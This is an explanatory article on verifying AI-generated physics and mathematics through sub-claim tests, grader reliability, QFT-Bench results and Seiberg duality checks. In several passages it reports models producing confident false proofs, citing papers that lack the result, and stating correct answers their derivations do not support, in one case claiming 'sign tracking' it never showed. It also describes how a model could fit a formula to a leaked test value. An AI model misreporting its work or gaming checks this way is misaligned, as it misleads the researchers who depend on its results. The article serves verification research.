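# Checking AI-generated physics and mathematics by splitting claims into testable conditions

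## What it means to check a claim in parts

Language models now produce derivations, formulas and proofs in physics and mathematics faster than specialists can read them. One way to cope with the volume is to check each claim in parts. A claim here is any statement, formula or derivation that a model presents as correct. A physicist or mathematician splits it into sub-claims, precise parts that are each true or false separately, instead of reading it from beginning to end. A verifier, which is a program, model or person, then tests each sub-claim. The resulting audit report lists every sub-claim with its result, including any that the verifier could not test. A claim that fails goes back to the model for repair.

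Most of the tests are already routine in science. Physicists check whether the two sides of an equation have the same units, whether a formula reduces to a known one in a simple limit, and whether it respects the symmetries and conservation laws of the problem. *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists the same checks among those that language models must learn to run on their own output.

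### Fluent errors and the cost of reading

The tone of a model's answer doesn't show whether the answer is right. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, observe that right and wrong answers arrive in the same polished, confident style, so a researcher has to re-derive a result before relying on it. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), which reports work done with an AI system, describes the system's typical failure as "fluent, plausible, incorrect output". A reduction with a subtle mistake looked exactly like a valid one. The project's worst setbacks came when the author put off a check, because the error then spread into later work and the contradiction surfaced far from its cause.

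A correct final answer does not guarantee valid reasoning either. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on AI tools for economic theory, cites evidence that models reach correct answers through invalid steps, so a grader who looks only at the answer overrates them. It also cites BrokenMath, a 2025 benchmark of false theorems, on which the strongest model then tested returned a confident "proof" about 29% of the time. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, evaluators found invented research papers and impossible constructions in answers to a discrete mathematics problem. In physics, an answer can also be physically wrong even when its algebra is correct. For example, Lu and colleagues describe how a language model, when modeling a quantum system in contact with its surroundings, may place the spins of the system and those of the surroundings on the same lattice sites.

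Errors also tend to be where a quick reader will miss them. First Proof tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions the contributing mathematicians have not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project's referees found AI solutions handled routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that did not contain the result. Someone who checks only a few pages of such a proof will probably pick the careful ones.

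Checking AI-generated mathematics by reading all of it takes a lot of expert time. In June 2026, First Proof needed 30 expert referees to grade 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each. For the following batch, according to First Proof (2026), 30 reviewers met for two days in October to grade the answers of five systems to ten problems. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had produced its ten answers for $36 in total. An earlier batch had no formal grading, and Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that some of its solutions proved nearly impossible to vet. Research use also requires a lot of reading for few results. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which an AI system and then human experts screened 700 conjectures labelled open. The experts classed 13 as addressed, and eight of these already had solutions in the literature.

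Referees could not check some long proofs even before language models existed. *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* (The Indian Express) describes Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres. Referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify it after years of review, and Hales turned to computers to check it. The difference now is quantity. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, and *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that some were incomprehensible even to experts.

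Someone who splits a claim into parts still has to choose the conditions and make sure they bear on the claim. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), on AI agents that analyse physics data, warns that verifying a complex analysis can become as hard as writing it by hand, so the bottleneck moves to verification. Splitting saves effort when testing the conditions is much easier than reading the whole argument.

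### Refutation, necessary conditions and proof

If a claim implies a condition and that condition is false, the claim is false too. If the condition is true, the claim may still be false, because many wrong claims can imply the same condition. Logicians call this a necessary condition, and physicists usually call it a consistency condition. *Automation and Validation*, an essay on checking AI output, gives the everyday example of a transaction, whose inputs must equal its outputs. If the accounts do not balance, they contain an error, but balanced accounts may still record a payment to the wrong person.

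A proof goes further by deriving the claim itself from stated assumptions, so the claim holds wherever the assumptions do. A proof can be short. For example, substituting a number into an equation and calculating is enough to confirm that the number solves it. Mathematicians use the word "certificate" for evidence of this kind, which settles a question with far less work than finding the answer. Yu (2026) uses the word in a weaker sense in *DualityCert*, a program that tests claimed equivalences between quantum field theories. Yu's "consistency certificate" means that at least one tested condition passed and none failed, but the equivalence may still be unproved.

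Both refutation and proof depend on translating the original claim correctly into something testable. A failed condition refutes the claim only if the claim implies that condition and the verifier has computed it correctly. A valid proof may also establish a different statement from the one intended. *Automation and Validation* mentions formally verified collision-avoidance software whose guarantee covered only objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude. *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026), a physics paper that ends with advice on machine-made proofs, similarly cautions that a checked proof gives strong assurance that a formal theorem follows from its formal assumptions, but none that the theorem matches the informal statement.

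Several kinds of verifier appear in current work.

- Computer algebra systems such as SymPy manipulate formulas symbolically and can often show that two expressions are equal, although a failure to do so does not always mean that they differ. The graders in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) therefore used SymPy first and turned to a language model when SymPy found no match.
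- Numerical evaluation puts numbers into a formula and compares the result with a trusted value. A clear mismatch at one point refutes an equation, whereas agreement at a hundred points leaves the others open.
- A proof assistant such as Lean is software in which people or models write definitions and proofs as code. A small trusted core, the kernel, accepts or rejects each proof, and the statement of a theorem lists its assumptions.
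- A model judge is a language model whose task is to decide whether a derivation or answer is correct. It can read ordinary prose, which the other programs cannot, but *Theorist Toolbox* reports near-perfect scores from such judges for demonstrably false derivations.
- A human expert can notice that a condition is missing or beside the point. For physics in ordinary language, according to *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026), the signal that separates sound AI proposals from unsound ones usually still comes from a human reviewer.

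Dividing the work well between verifiers can considerably reduce how much a person has to read. Medvedev and colleagues had two AI agents answer four small scientific questions, such as how a cup of coffee cools, with proofs in Lean. The complete proofs ran from 115 to 428 lines, but the human reviewer read only the assumptions and conclusions, which were between 16 and 97 lines per proof.

### A worked example: the period of a pendulum

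A simple pendulum is a point mass on a rigid, weightless rod, swinging without friction. For small swings its period is T₀ = 2π√(l/g), where l is the length of the rod and g the acceleration due to gravity. Wider swings take longer. Suppose that someone asks a model for the first correction when the pendulum starts from rest at an angle θ, in radians, and that the model claims

T = T₀(1 + θ²/8), up to terms of order θ⁴.

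Suppose it also gives this derivation. Let φ be the angle at time t. The equation of motion is φ″ = −(g/l) sin φ. For moderate angles, replace sin φ by φ − φ³/6 and try the solution φ = θ cos ωt. The cube of cos ωt equals ¾ cos ωt plus a faster oscillation, which is negligible at this order. Substitution then gives ω² = (g/l)(1 − θ²/8). A lower frequency means a longer period in the same proportion, and the result follows.

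The easiest tests come first. The right-hand side is a time multiplied by a pure number, so the units agree. As θ goes to zero, T goes to T₀, as it must. Replacing θ with −θ doesn't change T, which is correct because, by symmetry, a release from the left takes as long as one from the right. The claim passes all three tests, but so does every formula T₀(1 + cθ²), so these tests can't catch a wrong value of c. *An Approximate Expression for the Large Angle Period of a Simple Pendulum* derives the form of the period from dimensional analysis, which leaves the dependence on the angle undetermined.

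A numerical test can. Villarino (2012), in *The AGM Simple Pendulum*, gives the exact period as an integral. Divided by T₀, it reads

T/T₀ = (2/π) ∫ du / √(1 − sin²(θ/2) sin² u), with u running from 0 to π/2.

This is the average of the integrand over the interval. At θ = 1, about 57°, the integrand equals 1.0000 at u = 0, 1.0629 at u = π/4 and 1.1395 at u = π/2. The trapezium rule, which gives the two end values half weight, yields (0.5000 + 1.0629 + 0.5698)/2, or about 1.066. A finer integration gives 1.0663. The claim gives 1.125, which is 5.5% too high.

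The verifier could be wrong, so the reference value also needs checking. The table on the web page *simple pendulum* gives T/T₀ as 1.03997 at 45° and 1.07318 at 60°, and 1.0663 lies between them, as it should. Villarino also quotes rigorous lower and upper bounds on the ratio, (θ/2)/sin(θ/2) and √(θ/sin θ). At θ = 1 these are about 1.043 and 1.090, which rules out 1.125 without any numerical integration.

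Another test isolates the coefficient by subtracting 1 from the exact ratio T/T₀ and dividing by θ². The result is 0.0663 at θ = 1, 0.0634 at θ = 0.5 and 0.0625 at θ = 0.1. It approaches 1/16 as θ decreases, but the claimed coefficient is 1/8.

The audit report below also has a column for the repaired formula, T₀(1 + θ²/16).

| Condition | Test | Coefficient 1/8 | Coefficient 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
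| Both sides are times | Units | Pass | Pass |
| T → T₀ as θ → 0 | Limit | Pass | Pass |
| Same period for θ and −θ | Symmetry | Pass | Pass |
| Within 1% of the exact period at θ = 1 (1.0663 T₀) | Numerical integration | Fail (1.125) | Pass (1.0625) |
| T/T₀ between 1.043 and 1.090 at θ = 1 | Rigorous bounds | Fail | Pass |
| (T/T₀ − 1)/θ² → 0.0625 as θ → 0 | Numerical evaluation at small angles | Fail (0.125) | Pass |
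| Growth of the period without limit as θ → π | None | Not applicable: the claim concerns small angles | Not applicable |
| Each step of the derivation is valid | None | Not tested | Not tested |

The units, limit and symmetry are correct, so the mistake must be in the part of the derivation that produces the number 8. The factor 1 − θ²/8 applies to ω², but the period depends on ω, so the last step should take the square root, which halves the correction and gives 1/16.

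At θ = 1, the repaired formula falls 0.0038 short of the exact ratio. The next term of the series in Villarino's paper, 11θ⁴/3072, accounts for 0.0036 of that. The shortfall also has the right sign, because cutting off the standard series at any term gives a lower limit on the period, as Gatland (2007) points out in *Systematic approximations for the period of a finite amplitude pendulum*.

Passing these checks does not prove that the coefficient is 1/16. Villarino's derivation proves it by expanding the integrand with the binomial theorem and integrating term by term. The first correction is ¼ sin²(θ/2), which is about θ²/16 for small θ. Daniel Bernoulli published the formula in 1747.

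The choice of test point and tolerance matters as much as the choice of condition. At θ = 0.1, the wrong formula gives 1.00125 and the exact ratio is 1.00063. A verifier that compared periods only at that angle, with the same 1% tolerance, would have accepted the wrong coefficient. This would have been a false pass, meaning a wrong claim that satisfies every condition tested.

### What a pass is worth

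How much a pass should raise confidence depends on how often wrong claims pass the same test. Let p be the probability that a claim is right before any test, and let q be the chance that a wrong claim passes. If right claims always pass, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a claim which has passed is right:

p / (p + (1 − p)q).

If 30% of claims are right (p = 30%) and 20% of wrong claims pass a test (q = 20%), then out of 1,000 claims, all 300 right ones pass and so do 140 of the 700 wrong ones. A claim that passes is therefore right in 300 cases out of 440, or about 68%. A second test with the same q, whose errors are independent of the first test's, leaves only 28 of the 140 wrong claims and raises the probability to 300 out of 328, or about 91%. If the two tests always agree, the second removes no wrong claims and the probability stays at 68%.

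Real pairs of tests usually fall between these two cases. If the second test caught half of the 140 wrong claims that passed the first, a claim that passed both would have an 81% probability of being correct. In the pendulum example, a formula with a wrong coefficient always passes the units, limit and symmetry tests (q = 100%). If the coefficient had a 30% probability of being correct before those tests, it still has a 30% probability after passing them all.

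Tests that share a source of error can all miss the same error. Two numerical methods will agree on the value of an integral even if someone copied the integral wrongly. Stepping the equation of motion forward in time would be a more independent check, because it does not use the integral.

Two model judges may judge alike even when different companies made them. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes a test on 225 mathematical problems translated into Lean, all of them already under suspicion. A Gemini model and a GPT model judged whether each translation was faithful, meaning that it said what the original problem said. They agreed on 90.7% of the statements, but both called most translations unfaithful, and independent judges who did so at the same rates would have agreed on about 78%. Both judges called 17 translations faithful.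 The researchers then sent a follow-up prompt which asserted that the problem had a single answer although Lean accepted two, and asked why the judge thought the translation faithful. Both judges reversed all 17 verdicts. The prompt contained a relevant argument as well as a hint of the desired answer, so the reversals may have been corrections. Either way, both judges changed their verdicts together, and their earlier agreement had added little protection against error.

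The starting probability p also matters, and it varies a great deal. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses a benchmark built from the AI proofs of First Proof's second batch. It excludes one system with very many errors and keeps only the proofs on which the referees agreed. Of these 16 proofs, 3 were correct. With p at 3/16 and q at 20%, the probability that a proof is correct is 54% after one pass and 85% after two independent passes. Four months later, the best system in First Proof's next batch solved 9 problems out of 10. With p at 90% and the same q, a single pass gives 98%. But q may not stay the same as p rises, because better models may make mistakes that are harder to catch.

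### The repair loop

A failed test is also information for a second attempt. In a repair loop a model proposes a claim, a verifier tests it, and the model receives some account of the failures and revises. The cycle ends when the claim passes or the budget runs out. Yu names five reusable ingredients:

- a fixed format for the claim, so that a program can read it
- a set of conditions that the claim must satisfy
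- a record of the outcome of every condition
- a rule for how much of that record the model sees
- a final judge at least as strict as the tests used along the way.

Yu presents this as a pattern drawn from a single program, and does not claim to have validated it as a general framework.

The pendulum example shows why the feedback rule and the final judge matter. Suppose the verifier gives the model the correct ratio at θ = 1, which is 1.0663. The model can then return T₀(1 + 0.0663θ²), which matches to four decimal places at θ = 1 but has the wrong coefficient. Feedback that names only the failed condition gives the model less to copy, so Yu's program withholds the numbers it computes. A final test withheld from the model, such as checking the coefficient at small angles, would reject the fitted formula.

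Loops of this kind already run on larger problems. *Towards Verifiable and Self-Correcting AI Physicists for Quantum Many-Body Simulations* (2026) describes PhysVEC, a system that writes simulation programs and tests their code, physical assertions and numerical convergence. The paper reports large improvements in how many programs run and give physically valid results. It also reports that some mistakes can survive several rounds, such as subtle inaccuracies in the Hamiltonian, the expression for the energy that defines the physical system under study. In *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026), AI agents reviewed one another's proofs about algorithms. The reviews caught many bugs but did not guarantee correctness. When a review exposed a flaw, the system often made a local patch where a change of approach might have worked better.

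## Comparing a model's formula with a known answer

The easiest claim to check is the answer to a problem that somebody has already solved. The verifier then tests one condition, whether the model's final formula equals the reference answer. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* applied this method in October 2026 to 75 problems in quantum field theory, which treats particles as excitations of fields and underlies the Standard Model of particle physics.

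### The QFT-Bench problems and their grading

The problems in the QFT-Bench benchmark range from hard graduate exercises to early research topics. Eighteen concern supersymmetric theories and 15 concern conformal field theories, which universities usually teach in specialized courses. The other 42 cover six core areas, such as quantum electrodynamics and renormalization. The researchers wrote some problems themselves and adapted others from textbooks and lecture notes, changing them enough that a model could not easily retrieve the answer. Every problem has a closed-form reference answer and a step-by-step solution.

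A question must be worded carefully to have only one right answer. A trial run with Claude Sonnet 5 exposed missing assumptions, undefined notation and unstated conventions in the questions, which the researchers then corrected. For example, one problem asks for two matrices that describe how a pair of quantities changes when a parameter loops around a special point. Reversing the loop inverts each matrix, and swapping the two quantities rearranges the entries. The final wording specifies the loop's direction and the order of the quantities, because otherwise a correct answer might not match the reference.

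The researchers tested 39 models, 22 proprietary and 17 open-source. Each model had to put its final answer in a box. A program extracted that answer and used SymPy to compare it with the reference. If SymPy did not accept the answer, Claude Opus 5 marked it correct or incorrect after receiving the question, the reference solution and the model's solution. Its instructions were to accept equivalent rewritings but reject an answer to a different question, such as m² when the problem is to find m.

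GPT-6.1-Sol answered all 75 problems correctly, and five other models each missed one. Twelve models scored above 95%. Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.1 70B tied for the lowest score, 41.3%. The scores from SymPy alone look very different, as this selection shows.

| Model | SymPy alone | Final score | Answers that only the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 68.0% | 100% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.0% | 98.7% | 20 |
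| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.3% | 98.7% | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 64.0% | 94.7% | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.3% | 85.3% | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.0% | 74.7% | 8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 33.3% | 41.3% | 6 |

If SymPy alone did the grading, Opus 4.6 would rank above both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, and Kimi K3 would tie with Llama 4 Maverick. Nearly a third of GPT-6.1-Sol's perfect score depends on the judge. SymPy leaves so much undecided because of how programs compare formulas.

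### How a program decides that two formulas are equal

One QFT-Bench problem concerns Bhabha scattering, in which an electron and a positron collide and fly apart again. It asks how likely the particles are to scatter at each angle, in terms of the fine-structure constant α and three variables s, t and u that describe the energies and momenta. The reference answer and the answer from Opus 5 both begin with πα²/s. The rest of the reference answer is

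t²/s² + s²/t² + u²(1/s + 1/t)²

and the rest of Opus 5's answer is

(s² + u²)/t² + 2u²/(st) + (t² + u²)/s².

A program that compared the two as text would call them different. One remedy is to rewrite both in a normal form, a standard form that all equal expressions share. For a polynomial, the program multiplies out the brackets, collects like terms and sorts them, and two polynomials are equal exactly when their coefficients agree. For fractions, it first finds a common denominator. Here the denominator is s²t², and both numerators become

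s⁴ + t⁴ + s²u² + 2stu² + t²u².

The formulas are therefore equal.

Many expressions have no convenient normal form. For these, a computer algebra system can subtract one expression from the other and try to simplify the difference to zero, using rules such as sin²x + cos²x = 1. If it reaches zero, the two are equal, provided that every rule it used holds for the values in question. It can fail to reach zero for equal expressions if it lacks the right rule.

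The program can also put in random numbers. If two polynomials differ, then their difference P is a nonzero polynomial, and it can vanish at only a small share of points. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma makes this precise. Let d be the total degree of P, meaning the largest sum of exponents in any of its terms. Choose a value for each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set S. Then

probability that P = 0 ≤ d/|S|,

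where |S| is the number of elements in S. With one variable, this follows from the fact that P has at most d roots, and induction extends it to any number of variables.

For d = 20 and |S| = 1,000,000, the bound is 20/1,000,000, or 1 in 50,000. Testing a second independent point lowers it to 1 in 2.5 billion. The bound cannot be improved in general, because if S is the set of whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, the polynomial (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − 20) is zero at exactly 20 of them.

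The bound assumes exact arithmetic, for instance with whole numbers, because rounding can make it hard to tell zero from a very small value. It also assumes that whoever wrote the formula could not predict the test points. Anyone who knows them can write a formula that agrees with the reference at those points and nowhere else, like the pendulum formula fitted to one test angle.

Both algebra and random points can also reject a correct answer if the program lacks a relation between the variables. In the Bhabha problem, the electron's mass is negligible, which implies s + t + u = 0. A model could use this relation to shorten its answer to

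(s⁴ + t⁴ + u⁴)/(s²t²).

At s = 3, t = −1 and u = −2, the short form and the reference both equal 98/9. But a program that treats the variables as independent might test s = 3, t = −1 and u = 1. It would get 83/9 from the short form and 86/9 from the reference, and would wrongly report that the answers differ. The program should choose only s and t at random and calculate u from them.

Physics has many hidden relations that can keep a symbolic test from recognizing equivalent answers. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* mentions different conventions and different choices of gauge, which are different mathematical descriptions of the same physical situation.

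### Richardson's theorem

Answers in physics often contain exponentials, sines and roots as well as polynomials. For a wide class of such expressions no perfect equality test exists, as Daniel Richardson proved in 1968. Weisstein, in *Richardson's Theorem*, defines the class as everything that can be built from these ingredients:

- the rational numbers, π and ln 2
- the variable x
- addition, multiplication and composition, which means putting one expression inside another
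- the sine, exponential and absolute value functions.

The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every expression E in this class, whether E = 0 for all x. Two expressions are equal exactly when their difference is zero, so no algorithm can decide equality for the whole class either. *The removal of π from some undecidable problems involving elementary functions* shows that some related questions, such as whether a function has a root, remain undecidable for certain classes of expressions without π.

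Richardson's theorem rules out a program that always stops with the right answer, but a program can still handle a smaller class completely, as the normal form does for polynomials, or sometimes return "undecided".

The obstacle is confirming equality. If E is nonzero somewhere, a program that evaluates it at more and more rational points, with increasing precision, will eventually find a value that is clearly not zero, because every function in the class is continuous. If E is zero everywhere, the search never ends. No other method can confirm every true identity, because a program could then run that method alongside the search and one of the two would always finish, which would contradict the theorem.

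A symbolic test is therefore bound to fail in some cases, but in QFT-Bench, failures are more likely to come from unstated relations and differences of convention than from the undecidability that Richardson's theorem proves.

### A false pass from positive samples

Suppose a model claims that √(x²) = x. The symbol √ denotes the nonnegative root, so the left-hand side equals |x|, and the claim holds for every positive x but fails for every negative x. For example, both sides equal 3 at x = 3, but at x = −3 the left-hand side is 3 and the right-hand side is −3.

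If the verifier samples only positive numbers, the false claim |x| = x will pass even after a million tests. The Schwartz–Zippel bound does not rule this out, because it covers only polynomials, and |x| − x is not a polynomial and is zero on half of the number line. If positive and negative samples are equally likely, the probability that ten samples all miss the error is 1 in 1,024. Sampling only integers can also hide an error, because a false claim such as sin(πx) = 0 holds at every integer and fails everywhere else.

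The identity √(x²) = x is correct if x is a mass or a length, which is never negative, but a check that accepts it for a coordinate or a charge, which can be negative, gives a false pass. SymPy leaves √(x²) as it is unless the user declares that x is real or positive, so a careless declaration can create a false pass in algebra too.

*CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) describes a grading program that puts terms into a "positive canonical form" before SymPy simplifies them. If this step treats every symbol as positive, the program will accept √(x²) = x, even though this is false for negative x. That may be harmless for most of the benchmark's 520 problems in condensed matter physics, where many quantities are positive, but the audit report should state the assumption.

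### How reliable the graders are

Programs that compare answers reject correct ones far more often than they accept wrong ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used programs on answers to mathematical problems. Over 99% of the answers that the programs accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers. They accepted 78% on the hardest of the four mathematical datasets and less than 60% on general science questions. They rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, apparently because such models solve harder problems, whose answers come in more complicated forms. Scores from any fixed set of rules may therefore increasingly understate what new models can do.

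Checkers sometimes reject a correct formula because of its formatting. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives the example of a script that rejected f(x) = 2x, which matched the reference, because the model had put a box around it. A checker's settings also affect how many correct answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of verifier errors, including an audit of four configurations of common mathematics checkers. Given the same set of mathematically equivalent rewritings of reference answers, one configuration accepted 53.8% and another 95.2%.

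The audit also found that one configuration always wrongly accepted answers that were off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more. A relative tolerance of 0.01% would have this effect. That tolerance is reasonable for a measured quantity but wrong for a count, where 10,001 and 10,000 are different answers.

The reference answer can be wrong or incomplete. Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which researchers collected answers that a checker had marked wrong and found that 16.4% were correct. The checker had rejected these because the references omitted valid answers or the equality test failed.

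A model judge can recover some of the correct answers that a program rejects. Huang and colleagues, as in QFT-Bench, checked answers with a program first and then gave the rejected ones to a model. With small open models as judges, this raised the share of correct answers accepted by about 3 percentage points, and more than 98% of the accepted answers were still correct. But a judge can also be too lenient. In an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement*, OpenAI's o3 gave credit for a set of solutions that was only partly correct.

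To check Opus 5, the judge in QFT-Bench, three experts in quantum field theory graded 60 randomly chosen responses, four from each of 15 models. They agreed with Opus 5 on the correctness of 98% of the responses, and with GPT-5.6, which was tried as an alternative judge, on 92%. These are good results, but the sample is small, and a single disagreement in 60 is compatible with a long-run disagreement rate of up to about 9%. The sample was also drawn from all responses, so it presumably included many that SymPy could settle alone. Agreement may be lower on the ones that need a judge. A few verdicts could therefore change the order of the leading models, since one problem is worth 1.3 percentage points.

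Some graders award partial credit instead of a pass or fail. Wang and colleagues write each formula as a tree of operations and count the changes needed to turn the model's tree into the reference tree. Their score correlated strongly with expert ratings (0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), so it is useful for comparing models, but it is less useful for deciding whether a claim is true. For example, the pendulum formula with 1/8 in place of 1/16 is wrong, but its tree is almost the same as the correct formula's.

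### What a mismatch reveals

A failed comparison shows that the two answers differ, but not where the model went wrong. To find out, the QFT-Bench researchers had Opus 5 sort each incorrect response into one of four categories. They then compared the failures of the higher-scoring half of the 39 models with those of the rest.

| Cause of the wrong answer | Higher-scoring half | Other models |
|---|---|---|
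| Wrong physics or method | 23.4% | 47.2% |
| Slip in a calculation | 21.6% | 18.6% |
| Familiar formula used in place of the one required | 23.4% | 13.4% |
| Answer not in the requested form | 31.5% | 20.8% |

GPT-5.6-Luna made a method error when counting lines in a diagram of interacting particles. In the theory, a fermion interacts with a massive vector particle, and each of the V vertices supplies one end of a vector-particle line. An internal line uses two of these ends and an external line uses one, so the numbers of internal (I) and external (E) vector-particle lines must satisfy 2I + E = V. The model wrote I + E = V, which made its final formula wrong. GPT-5.6-Terra chose a suitable method for another problem but overlooked how the problem normalized the Higgs field, so its squared Higgs mass was twice the correct value.

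Other failures had little to do with calculating ability. Kimi K3 derived the reference answer, then multiplied it by the charge e to get a more familiar normalization, which the problem did not allow. Sonnet 5 found both solutions to a problem about a theory's lowest-energy states but lost the mark because it did not box them. Formatting errors like this were the most common failure among the stronger models, so part of their remaining error rate reflects how well they followed instructions. A repair loop should treat these errors differently from wrong derivations, so it needs more feedback than "incorrect".

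### Correct answers from wrong derivations

A match with the reference does not validate the steps that led to it. In one QFT-Bench problem, the model had to compute the determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix whose entries depend on two numbers, h and c. The correct matrix has 4h + c/2 and 4h(2h + 1) on its diagonal and 6h in both other places. Its determinant is

(4h + c/2) · 4h(2h + 1) − 36h² = 32h³ − 20h² + 4ch² + 2ch.

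Llama 4 Maverick gave 2h(16h² + 2ch − 10h + c), which expands to the same polynomial, so it is correct. But its derivation had produced 28h² + 8h for the second diagonal entry, and the model then put 4h(2h + 1) in the matrix without explaining the change. With the entry it had derived, the determinant would have been 112h³ − 4h² + 14ch² + 4ch. At h = c = 1, that is 126 instead of 18. The researchers suggest that in cases like this the model may have recalled the answer from its training data.

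Opus 4.6 did something similar when it calculated the central charge of a conformal field theory whose central charge depends on a parameter λ. The expression in its derivation simplifies to a constant, which would give a central charge of 2. The model then stated the correct formula, citing "careful sign tracking" that did not appear in the response.

*LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* reports that, on average over the 39 models, the derivation did not support 7.2% of the correct answers. The rate was roughly 20–40% for Llama models and close to zero for several of the strongest models. These figures are much less certain than the accuracy scores, because Opus 5 also judged the derivations and the experts agreed with it on only 73% of the 60 responses. The researchers excluded responses with too little derivation to assess.

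An unsupported derivation matters little if the user needs only the formula and has a reliable reference for it. But it is a serious flaw if someone intends to reuse the method on a new problem, because the model will have no known answer to recall and the mistake could make the result wrong.

### Results with no reference answer

A benchmark needs experts who already know the answers. *CMT-Benchmark*, a set of 50 research-level problems in condensed matter theory, relied on a worldwide panel of researchers to write and verify its problems and supply the solutions. That effort is worthwhile for comparing models, because many models can attempt the same problems, but it doesn't help check a new result, which has no reference answer. A high benchmark score raises the initial probability that a model's next formula is right, but it doesn't test that formula.

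A physicist can still compare a new formula with known results in special cases. Opus 5 ended its Bhabha solution with two such comparisons. The part of the formula that describes the electron and positron annihilating matches the known result for producing a pair of muons. The full formula also grows without limit as the scattering angle approaches zero, as formulas for scattering between other charged particles do. Neither comparison requires the full reference answer, but a wrong formula could pass both.

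## DualityCert and the tests of a claimed duality

A new result without a reference answer may still imply many conditions that a program can check. Yu built DualityCert to test such conditions for Seiberg duality, a low-energy equivalence between quantum field theories that Nathan Seiberg proposed in 1994. Nobody has proved the duality, so physicists judge it by whether its consequences hold.

### What Seiberg duality asserts

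Quantum chromodynamics (QCD) is the theory of the strong nuclear force. Its quarks come in three colours, and eight kinds of gluon carry the force between them. The number of colours determines the gauge group, which is SU(3) for QCD. Theorists also study versions of QCD with N colours, which have gauge group SU(N) and N² − 1 gluons. The quarks in these versions come in F flavours, or species, and the colour force acts on every flavour in the same way. Some versions are supersymmetric, meaning that every boson has a fermion partner. This extra symmetry lets physicists calculate some quantities exactly even where the forces are strong.

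Seiberg, in *Electric-Magnetic Duality in Supersymmetric Non-Abelian Gauge Theories* (1994), argued that two different supersymmetric theories have the same physics at long distances, or equivalently at low energies. The electric theory has N colours and F flavours of quarks Q and antiquarks Q̃. The magnetic theory has F − N colours, F flavours of quarks q and antiquarks q̃, and F² additional fields M that have no colour. Each M stands for a meson of the electric theory, which is a pair made of a quark and an antiquark. The M fields interact with the magnetic quarks through the superpotential

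W = M q q̃.

A superpotential is a polynomial in the fields that determines their interactions apart from the colour force.

With three colours and five flavours, the electric theory has the group SU(3) and 8 gluons, while the magnetic theory has the group SU(2), 3 gluons and 25 M fields. Seiberg explains that two descriptions of the same physics can have different gauge symmetries, and so different numbers of gluons, because a gauge symmetry is a redundancy in the way a theory is written. When F lies between 3N/2 and 3N (4.5 to 9 flavours for three colours), both theories also approach an interacting theory that looks the same at every length scale, and such a theory has no well-defined particles to count.

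The duality is useful because, as F decreases, the electric theory's interactions grow stronger, making it harder to calculate with, while the magnetic theory's interactions weaken, making it easier. At three colours and five flavours, the magnetic description is more convenient.

### Evidence without a proof

No explicit translation is available between the fields of the two theories. Writing one theory's fields in terms of the other's would be an obvious way to prove the duality. In *The Power of Duality* (1995), Seiberg describes the relation between the fields as complicated and non-local, which means that a magnetic field at one point is not simply a combination of electric fields at that point. He says the duality "points at a big gap in our current understanding of gauge theories". Yu adds that many central results of quantum field theory do not follow from a fixed set of axioms, and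 knows of no formal statement of Seiberg duality in any proof assistant.

Seiberg therefore worked out consequences of the duality and checked whether they held. *Lectures on 4d N=1 dynamics and related topics* (Tachikawa, 2018) goes through five such checks. Three compare the two theories' global symmetries, operators and anomalies, and DualityCert has versions of all three.

The remaining two tests change the theories and check whether the duality still holds. With three colours and six flavours, the magnetic group is also SU(3). If one flavour becomes very heavy, it drops out of the low-energy physics and leaves five, so the magnetic group should become SU(2). Seiberg showed that the mass term does break the magnetic SU(3) to SU(2). Applying the duality twice should also return the original theory. The dual of SU(2) with five flavours has the original 5 − 2 = 3 colours, and the extra meson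 fields acquire masses and drop out.

A later test, the superconformal index, covers infinitely many states at once. It is a signed count of quantum states, with a plus sign for bosons and a minus sign for fermions. Most states cancel in pairs, and the total does not change with the strength of the interactions, so a calculation with weak interactions also holds when they are strong. Dual theories must have equal indices. For Seiberg's SU(N) duality, this equality is now a theorem, because Dolan and Osborn (2008), in *Applications of the Superconformal Index for Protected Operators and q-Hypergeometric Identities*, reduced it to an identity between integrals that the mathematician Eric Rains had proved. Equal indices still do not prove the duality. Huang, Ren and Wang (2026) point out in *Superconformal Index Identities for Dual Gauge Theories* that the states that cancel do not affect the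 comparison, so two theories could have the same index and still differ in those states.

### The conditions that DualityCert computes

A claim in DualityCert is an ordered pair of theories, each described in a fixed, machine-readable format. Each description lists the gauge groups, the fields, the R-charge of each field and the terms of the superpotential with their coefficients. Theorists draw such a theory as a quiver, a graph in which each node is a gauge group SU(N) and each arrow between two nodes is a field with a colour from both groups. A theory can also include fields without colour, such as M.

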